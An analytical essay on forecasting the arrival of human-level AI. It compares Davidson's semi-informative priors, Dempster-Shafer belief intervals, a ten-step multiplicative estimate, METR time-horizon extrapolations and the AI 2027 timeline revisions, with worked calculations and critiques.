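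Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. When they republished the essay in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that giving numbers is usually good and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. They accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are meaningful. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance that machines would reach "parity" with people before 2040, but thought it gave governments little useful information because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

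Forecasts of human-level AI fall somewhere in between. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, but people can check predictions about the steps leading up to it. Most of the disputed probabilities are also too large for the problem with tiny risks to matter much.

Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, asked in a comment whether uncertainty doesn't count against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development were likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know what would increase it. They also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high.

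Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is unequal, since a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification. For the same reason, they list ways forecasters may exaggerate the risk and set aside ways forecasters may underestimate it. That is a defensible rule about when a government may restrict people, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, and a list of biases that all point one way can't show that forecasters are biased overall. They also say that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, if one must trust somebody's numbers. But the Forecasting Research Institute later found that the experts did better on the tournament's short-range questions about AI.

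It may be possible to build a record like the one astronomers have of small impacts. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of different sizes, from a thousand deaths upward. The forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked against what happens, and the results may be informative about the larger ones. But the same physics applies to small and large meteorites, while nobody knows whether small and large AI disasters have the same causes.

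Avoiding probabilities is also harder than it looks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not tried to quantify probabilities, but they describe what they consider the median outcome, which implies a 50% chance on either side.

### Preparing for an event and expecting it

The more preparation costs, the more likely an event must be to justify it. Suppose the early arrival of human-level AI would cause $200 billion of damage in an unprepared country, and preparation would have a 50% chance of preventing that damage. Preparing would then save an average of $100 billion if human-level AI arrived early. A $1 billion program would be worth it if the chance of early arrival were above 1%, but a $50 billion program would need a chance above 50%.

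A modest program therefore needs only a modest claim about timing, and people who give very different dates can support much of the same work. The legal research group LawAI argues that governments should keep their options open, and it assumes only a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slower change, also want governments to prepare. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) sets out their proposals for making society more resilient without restricting what companies can release.

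The danger is in using a small probability to justify expensive measures by making the stakes enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, a one-in-a-billion chance of it justifies as much as a 1% chance does, and it no longer matters whether human-level AI is near.

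People also treat "we can't rule it out" as if it meant "we should expect it". Someone who gives human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years hasn't ruled it out, but is 99% sure that it won't arrive by then. Raising that estimate to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, and raising it to 50% takes a ratio of 99.

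## Two formal ways to represent ignorance about the date

Someone who knows almost nothing about the date of human-level AI still needs a starting probability before they can use evidence to raise or lower it, and ignorance alone can't supply one. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, derives a starting probability from how many years researchers have already tried without success and how long other ambitious projects took. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes recording ignorance separately instead of converting it into a probability.

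Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, and thought reasonable assumptions could give anything from 1% to 18%. Neither method supports the argument that AGI is fairly likely to come soon because nobody knows when it will come. In Davidson's model, being less sure how hard the problem is can even lower the probability of early arrival.

### Seventy failed trials

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After N sunrises and no failures, his rule of succession gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that the sun will rise the next day. After n failures and no successes, the probability of success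 on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

Davidson applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted each year of research since the 1956 Dartmouth conference as a trial. After 64 failures, the rule gave a 20% chance of success in the 16 years to 2036.

He thought this was too high, because the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten. People who know that ambitious research usually takes a long time would never have accepted those odds. The rule's early predictions also depend on how long a trial lasts. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month.

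Davidson therefore let the chance of success on the first trial be 1/k, with k chosen to suit the problem. In the simplest version, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + k). The chance that the next m trials all fail is then

(n + k − 1)/(n + k) × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) × … × (n + k + m − 2)/(n + k + m − 1)

Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (n + k − 1)/(n + m + k − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

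m/(n + m + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2. In general, the odds of success within the first k − 1 years, as judged at the start, are even.

The table applies the formula to the ten years from 2027 to 2036, after 70 years without success from 1957 to 2026. These figures are a new calculation, not Davidson's.

| First-trial probability | Years to even odds, as seen in 1956 | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the ten years to 2036 |
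|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 90.9% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure should greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected human-level AI right away, but barely change the estimate of someone who expected it to take centuries. Past failure is therefore a good reason to distrust high estimates, but only weak support for very low ones. Someone who gives human-level AI a 1% chance by 2036 can't get that figure from the failures alone, because their starting estimate for 1956 must already have treated the problem as extremely hard.

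At 1/300, Davidson's calculation gave a 4.2% chance for the 16 years to 2036. The figure for the ten years that remain is 2.6%, lower mostly because less time is left. The chance for a single year has fallen only slightly, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

### Choosing the first-trial probability from history

Because k matters so much, Davidson estimated it from four reference classes. The last column of the table again gives the formula's result for 70 failures.

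| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Above 0.3%; cautious 2.6%, optimistic 7.8% |
| Very powerful technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | There were about ten, and fewer than 0.5 should succeed per decade | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
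| Technologies that transformed work and society | History contains perhaps two | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 open ones each year | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

He considered the first class the most relevant and the last, conjectures, the least relevant, although the conjecture data, from AI Impacts, were the best he had. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. At 1/300, the chance of success in the first hundred years of research is 25%.

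Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak. The eleven technologies were all successes, so the list omits fields that are still failing after two centuries. His cautious estimate is partly an attempt to correct for this. He also chose the four classes because he could get numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant. His reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply, hard business problems, and the time from first conceiving of a technology to realizing it. He wasn't sure what probabilities these would produce.

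The answer therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference class. But within his preferred range, the chance by 2036 is about 1% to 6% when each year counts as one trial. Defending an estimate of 30% would require a different kind of trial, or evidence that the model leaves out.

The starting date matters less if early years are given less weight than recent ones. People have always tried to make their work easier, so a critic could start counting in 5000 BC, and thousands of years of failure would then push the chance close to zero. Davidson replied that a year in the Bronze Age shouldn't count as much as a year today. He weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduced the period before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, including those trials lowered the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to about 3%.

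A later start has a larger effect if the first-trial probability is high. Davidson also considered starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Laplace's rule would then give a 27% chance by 2036 instead of 12%, because there would be only 26 failures to count. A first-trial probability of 1/300 would give a chance of only 3.0%.

### Counting researchers or computing power

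If each year is one trial, 1960, when there were few AI researchers, counts as much as 2026. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the work needed.

To keep the two versions comparable, he assumed that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for US research since 1930, should get the same forecast from both. AI research appeared to be growing at about 11%. At that rate, a year contains about two and a half times as many trials as in an ordinary field, so 70 calendar years count as about 174 ordinary ones and the next ten as about 25. With k still at 300, the formula gives

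25/(174 + 25 + 299) ≈ 5%

about double the figure for calendar years. Past failures have multiplied by the same factor as future chances, so it may seem odd that the result rises at all. It rises because k is so large that the failures have little influence, while every additional future trial counts almost in full. Under Laplace's rule, the same change would make almost no difference.

In the third version, a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. Davidson expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold by 2036, and spending on the largest training run to reach between $100 million and $100 billion. He also used speculative comparisons with the computation in a human childhood and in the whole of evolution. As of 2020, his central estimates for 2036 were 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researchers and 15% when counting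 computing power.

The published 8% combines the three versions. Davidson gave each an initial weight of 30% and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updated all the weights to account for the failure to develop AGI so far, which reduced the weight of versions that had made early AGI more likely.

His forecasts of spending and computing prices are now more than five years old, so the 15% needs recalculating before anyone relies on it. He did publish an adjusted figure for the case where AGI had not arrived by 2025, which lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

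### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that AGI is possible. As m grows, m/(n + m + k − 1) approaches 100%, so AGI always arrives eventually, however large k is. Davidson put a 10% weight on impossibility to allow for the chance that this assumption is wrong. Suppose someone starts with a 20% weight on impossibility and a first-trial probability of 1/300 otherwise. After 70 failures, the weight on impossibility has risen to 24%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.0%, compared with 2.6% if impossibility is given no weight. With Laplace's rule, the weight on impossibility would have risen from 20% to 95%. Davidson considered such a large increase another reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities.

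The model also makes 1957 the most likely year for success, which is absurd for a project that has to be done in stages. Davidson tried versions with several separate tasks or steps, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, and the results for 2036 changed by less than a factor of two. But those versions treat the number of remaining tasks as unknown and possibly just one. If three independent problems are known to remain, and each has gone unsolved since 1956, the 20% chance from Laplace's rule falls to 0.8%. Sceptics who list separate abilities that AI still lacks are making this kind of claim. It could justify a much lower estimate, but they have to show that the problems remain and that solving one wouldn't help with the others.

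The model can do without literal trials. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post about the model, called it useless because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. This is a fair description of research, but Davidson pointed out that the model can be read as a distribution over how much time or effort AGI will take. Choosing k then means estimating how many years a sensible person in 1956 should have allowed for an even chance of success. That estimate is still a guess, but it doesn't require identifying a first trial.

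Two of Davidson's academic reviewers also complained that a final estimate with a decimal place was far too precise for such vague inputs. He didn't consider anything beyond the first significant figure meaningful either.

The result is meant as a starting point. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual reports on how many people were working on AI, how much computing power they used, and whether AGI had arrived. This person knows nothing about ChatGPT or expert surveys, so the estimate doesn't conflict with the expert panel's higher figures, which take such things into account. The estimate is also poorly suited to distinguishing between definitions of human-level AI, because nobody can judge k precisely enough to separate AGI from a slightly easier target.

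### Belief and plausibility

Another reviewer objected to using a single probability. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so, by symmetry, does a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Davidson's model can distinguish the two by how their probabilities change with evidence. After ten tails in a row, Laplace's rule gives the unknown coin a 1 in 12 chance of heads on the next toss, while the fair coin stays at 1 in 2. But someone who hears only "50%" can't tell which coin it describes.

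Lohn's brief uses a method meant to show that difference. The brief is about catastrophe from AI, not timing, but the method works for any claim. In Dempster-Shafer theory, where the method comes from, a person divides a total weight of 1 into one part for the evidence supporting a claim, one for the evidence against it, and one left uncommitted because they don't know. Belief is the weight for the claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the weight against it.

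Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, and one has a star and two are blank. Belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, since only one side certainly has one. Plausibility is 4/6, since the three unseen sides might all have stars too. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

Suppose someone puts a weight of 0.1 on the evidence that human-level AI will arrive by 2036 and 0.3 on the evidence that it won't, and leaves 0.6 uncommitted. The claim that it will arrive by then has a belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.7. The claim that it won't has a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.9. The two beliefs add up to only 0.4, whereas the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 1.

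Lohn converts the weights into a probability by ignoring the uncommitted part, which gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. Very different states of knowledge produce the same figure. The first and last rows below use weights from the brief.

| For | Against | Uncommitted | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, ignoring uncommitted weight | Probability, splitting it evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
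| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% | 49.9% |

A survey that asks only for probabilities could record 25% for both the person in the first row, who has a settled view, and the person in the last, who knows almost nothing. The last column shows a weakness in the conversion, since splitting the uncommitted weight evenly is as easy to defend as ignoring it but doubles the answer for the person who knows least. People can report belief and plausibility without turning their ignorance into a single probability, but anyone who has to place a bet will still need to do so.

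Lohn recommends asking experts not only how probable an event is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers could show what the experts disagree about. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's probability of catastrophe was about 250 times the sceptics'. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle have held the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differed only over the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. Nobody asked the groups these questions, but based on the reasons they gave, Lohn thinks their beliefs probably differed too.

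### Combining two experts

The method is harder to use with several experts, because the result depends on what they meant by their numbers. Suppose one expert is 15% confident that human-level AI will arrive by 2036, and another, with independent evidence, is 20% confident. If the rest of their weight is uncommitted, each has some evidence for early arrival and none against it. The combined belief is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is higher than either expert's own.

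If the experts instead meant that the remaining 85% and 80% count against early arrival, they agree on early arrival with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on later arrival with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so the belief in early arrival is 0.03/0.71, or about 0.04. Yager's rule adds the conflict to the uncommitted weight, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Without knowing what the experts meant by 15% and 20%, an analyst could report a belief of anything from 3% to 32%.

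Dempster's rule can also give bizarre results when experts disagree strongly. Suppose one expert puts 99% on arrival before 2030 and 1% on the 2060s, while another puts 99% on arrival after 2100 and 1% on the 2060s. The 2060s is the only period to which both give any weight, so the rule discards everything else and makes arrival then certain, although both experts thought it very unlikely. Multiplying their probabilities and rescaling would do the same. Yager's rule would leave nearly all the weight uncommitted, which is more sensible here but gives little information about the date.

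Both rules assume independent evidence, which AI forecasters rarely have. When experts interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging that keeps the result close to their individual views.

### When ignorance grows

The two methods differ most clearly when someone becomes more ignorant without gaining evidence for or against early arrival. Suppose the die turns out to have twelve sides. You have still seen one star and two blanks, but nine sides are now unknown instead of three. Belief in a star falls from 1/6 to 1/12 and plausibility rises from 4/6 to 10/12, but the probability based on the sides you have seen stays at 1/3.

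The same happens with the date if the person with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 decides to trust all of their evidence half as much. Their belief in arrival by 2036 falls to 0.05 and its plausibility rises to 0.85. Someone who knows nothing would have to give a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 both to the claim that human-level AI will arrive this year and to the claim that it won't arrive for a thousand years. Lohn says that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that motivate stronger policies. Acting on those numbers would be a mistake if ignorance were the only reason they were large, since the plausibility that nothing will happen would be large too.

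Davidson's model still gives a single probability when someone is more ignorant. It represents how firmly they hold their first-trial probability, 1/k, with a setting, v. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(k + n/v). The calculations so far have used a v of 1, and a lower v means being less sure how hard AGI is. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, his probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.1% if v is 10, 4.2% if it is 1 and 1.6% if it is 0.1. More ignorance makes early arrival less likely because someone who thinks the problem might be either easy or nearly hopeless will take decades of failure as strong evidence that it isn't easy.

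Being unsure about k can raise or lower the estimate. Someone who initially gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000 would, after 70 failures, put the chance by 2036 at about 2.7%. That is three times the 0.9% of someone sure of 1/1,000, but half the 5.6% of someone sure of 1/100. Doubt about one's assumptions pulls extreme estimates toward the middle, which strengthens the argument from uncertainty against a confident sceptic and weakens it against a confident optimist.

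### Whether an interval can guide a decision

A belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.7 can help a government settle some questions, even though they are far apart. Of the two preparation programs in the previous section, the cheap one needed a chance of early arrival above 1% and the expensive one needed a chance above 50%. An interval from 10% to 70% therefore justifies the cheap program and leaves the expensive one undecided. A government using a single figure of 25% would reject the expensive program, but only because someone had chosen to ignore the uncommitted weight. With the weights in the last row of the table, which leave 0.996 uncommitted, the interval would run from 0.1% to 99.7%, and even the cheap program would be undecided.

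This use of the interval treats belief and plausibility as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities. Lohn warns that this isn't always correct, especially after combining the judgments of experts who disagree. Lohn also concedes that people have had much more practice at estimating probabilities, and that weighing evidence for and against a catastrophe is still an attempt "to quantify the unknowable". The main purpose of the method is to improve communication rather than accuracy.

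Davidson's approach is useful for a decision that can't wait because it produces a figure, along with a list of assumptions that a critic can change one at a time. But readers may remember the 8% and forget the range of 1% to 18% around it. The interval is harder to misquote, but it gives no guidance on which point within it to act on. Information about what AI systems can do now and how quickly they are improving, which Davidson deliberately left out, would help both approaches most.

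## Two detailed cases: one against early arrival, one for it

Two other forecasts depend almost entirely on details Davidson left out, and they reach opposite conclusions. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%. In November 2026 the group behind Daniel Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

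Most of the gap between the forecasts comes from opposite views of how much AI will speed up its own development. The forecasts also concern different levels of AI, which explains part of the gap.

### Ten steps that must all succeed

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the definition of transformative AGI from an Open Philanthropy essay contest. It is AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks, including physical work, at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 for an hour's worth of human work. They stress that AI could become superhuman but expensive, or cheap but uneven in ability, without meeting this definition.

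They then listed ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones happen. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| People invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
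| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

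Sanders explained to critics that the 70% for wars is the chance of avoiding a war that would delay AGI beyond 2043, and that most wars would not do so.

Any calculation of this kind produces a low number unless every factor is close to certain. Ten factors of 90% multiply to only 35%. The factors would need a geometric mean of 93% to reach even odds, and 79% to reach 10%. The ten in the table have a geometric mean of 58%. The five derailment steps alone multiply to 38%, so a reader who accepts them can't put the overall probability above 38%, even if the technology is certain to work.

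Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated" to give a low result, so a sceptical reader should ask whether the framework is fair.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics suspect a multiple-stage fallacy here, in which a forecaster divides an event into many necessary stages, gives each a moderate probability and concludes that the event is very unlikely. The resulting estimate is too low if the stages tend to succeed together, if there are ways around some of them, or if the forecaster sets each probability slightly too low. This dispute is about whether the stages on one list are really separate, whereas the sceptics and the concerned in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed about which outcome needed the long list of stages.

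To see how much correlation can matter, suppose there is a 30% chance that human-level AI is a fairly easy problem, in which case each of five steps has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise it is a hard problem, and each step has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 48% chance overall, and multiplying the five chances as if the steps were independent gives 2.5%. The correct probability that all five succeed is 18%, because they are all likely to succeed if the problem is easy.

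Multiplying the probabilities still works if each one is conditional on the earlier successes. In the example, the first step has a 48% chance, but each success suggests that the problem is easy, so the chances of the next four are 64%, 78%, 85% and 88%. The product of all five is 18%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they estimated their probabilities in this way. They assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than people do today, and their 46% for that step would otherwise have been much lower. They also thought such a world would run a greater risk of disruptive regulation and war, so taking account of earlier successes lowered some of their probabilities. Their steps differ in difficulty, so it is not in itself a mistake that their probabilities don't rise down the table as those in the example do.

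This is hard to do well, though. To judge the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which four uncertain things have already gone right, and ignore how remote that world seems. Small biases compound, so shading each of ten probabilities down by a tenth of its value reduces the product by nearly two-thirds.

The objection about alternative routes is harder to answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose broad steps that don't depend on a particular algorithm. They commit firmly to only one technical claim, that transformative AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on semiconductor chips made in expensive factories. But some of the steps can substitute for one another. If developers find algorithms that use a hundredth of the expected computing power, the chips won't have to be as cheap or as plentiful. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that five random numbers have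 an above-average sum by calculating the chance that all five are above average.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their estimate of running costs averages over a wide range of possible computing needs, based partly on how much computation a human brain might perform. Sanders later said he could easily accept a somewhat lower figure, and that cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. Even at 36%, the final answer would be 0.9%.

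AI that can do research would make a bigger difference, because it could help invent better algorithms, chips and robots together, long before it could do a plumber's job for $25 an hour. Sanders thought his main disagreement with the critic was probably about how fast AI would improve itself. He also accepted that if the technology came early, wars and pandemics would be less likely to delay it past 2043. A reader who expects rapid self-improvement should therefore raise most of the probabilities in the table, including some that seem unrelated to technology. Raising only one will leave the answer close to the original.

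### Evidence on the ten steps since 2023

The best evidence about self-improvement so far is METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

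METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

These findings are evidence against low probabilities for the two steps about algorithms and learning. They also suggest that progress can accelerate without a matching acceleration in chip supply. They provide much less evidence about running costs and almost none about robots. If everything else were certain, the step about robots would still limit the chance of transformative AGI to 60%.

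The findings are also hard for outsiders to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

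There is also some evidence on the regulation step, and it is mixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down while safety measures catch up, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. With a voluntary slowdown of a year or two, AI that was due in 2028 would still arrive well before 2043.

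### Turning task lengths into a date

The case for early arrival started from a different kind of METR measurement. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes at a given success rate. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

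If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a longer one is

months needed = doubling time × log2(required horizon / current horizon)

The table shows how long it would take to go from 16 hours to one or three working years of 2,000 hours each. METR's long-run series, which began with models from 2019, doubled about every seven months, and several recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

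| Required horizon | Doublings | Wait at four months each | Wait at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three working years | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |

This arithmetic is illustrative and isn't anyone's forecast. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the calculation begins where the measurements become unreliable. Checking its later points would require longer tasks, which are slow and expensive to time.

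The starting point is also generous, because the best measured horizons of about 16 hours are for a 50% success rate, and Kokotajlo requires 80%. In the spring of 2026, the best 80% horizon was just over three hours. Growing from three hours to a working year takes 9.4 doublings, or 38 months at the faster rate and 66 at the slower one.

Tripling the required horizon adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. If it doubles every seven months instead, a one-year horizon arrives 21 months later. People who agree about the trend can therefore give similar dates even if they disagree a lot about how long a task AI must be able to do.

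### The curve behind *AI 2027*

Assuming a steady doubling time may be too cautious or too optimistic. *AI 2027* gave weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. There is some reason to expect this, because a person who can work well on a one-year project probably needs few new skills to handle a two-year one, so later doublings might come more easily.

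But once someone has chosen this kind of curve and its settings, the measured horizon hardly affects the latest possible date for reaching any given horizon. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The first seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds 4/0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point, whether it is 16 hours or 16 seconds today.

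The most detailed critique was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by titotal, a computational physicist. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to it, much of the critique concerned the lack of justification for the superexponential curve. The model had only about 300 lines of code. A short program can be a good model, but titotal wanted either a strong theoretical reason for the curve or a demonstration that it fitted existing data before anyone used it to make decisions.

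The forecasters had helped titotal check the critique, and in June 2025 they released a revised model that addressed some of the objections, though titotal thought most of them still applied. They also defended the model as the "least bad" one available, arguing that publishing a flawed model lets people see the reasoning and gives them something to improve. That justifies publication, but even the best available model can be too weak to support a date. The person who responded to titotal had already run the model with the chance of superexponential growth set near zero.

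The forecasters later conceded much of the point. In August 2026 they wrote that using time horizons had "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend will be, and different assumptions can change the forecast date enormously. It also isn't clear that any finite horizon would be enough to automate coding.

However, the date came mainly from an earlier judgment, not from the model. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. At the time, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers mainly had to train it for those. The numerical forecast came late in the project, when moving the story by a year would have required extensive rewriting, and it mostly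 served to explain their reasoning. Refuting the curve therefore removes one argument for 2027 but doesn't refute the earlier judgment.

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters expected. The model's median for that milestone was December 2028, but Lifland put his own at 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found.

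### The revisions of 2026

By 2026 the group was forecasting when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

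Kokotajlo made two main changes. He cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, after METR revised its measurements and new models kept up the fast trend. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple calculation above, starting from 16 hours, the two changes shorten the wait from 47 months to 28. The shorter doubling time accounts for about two-thirds of that reduction, though the real model has many more parts.

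Anyone can check the change in doubling time against METR's data, while the change in the required horizon is a judgment about something nobody has observed. Opus 4.6 may well be a good reason to lower the required horizon. But a forecaster who lowers it whenever a model is impressive, and never raises it when one disappoints, will always find the goal getting closer.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so

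months needed = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give 21 months, or the spring of 2028.

Nobody knows the present uplift with any precision. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With an uplift of 1.04, the wait would be 44 months. At the other extreme, Anthropic staff told METR in October that the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. If that figure were right and applied to coding, the wait would be only four months.

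The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people chose the settings for all three. AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of a simple uplift model before he set his own uplift figures.

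### Grading the scenario

The group also checks *AI 2027* against events. In April 2026 they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since they had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. They calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

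They consider the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", a clear success. The scenario was also about right in placing the leading Chinese developer roughly six months behind the leading American one; a later analysis put the gap at seven. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort, which has not happened, and that AI companies would be more secure than they are. The largest numerical error was about how important the public would consider AI, though the authors now suspect they chose a poor survey question to measure it.

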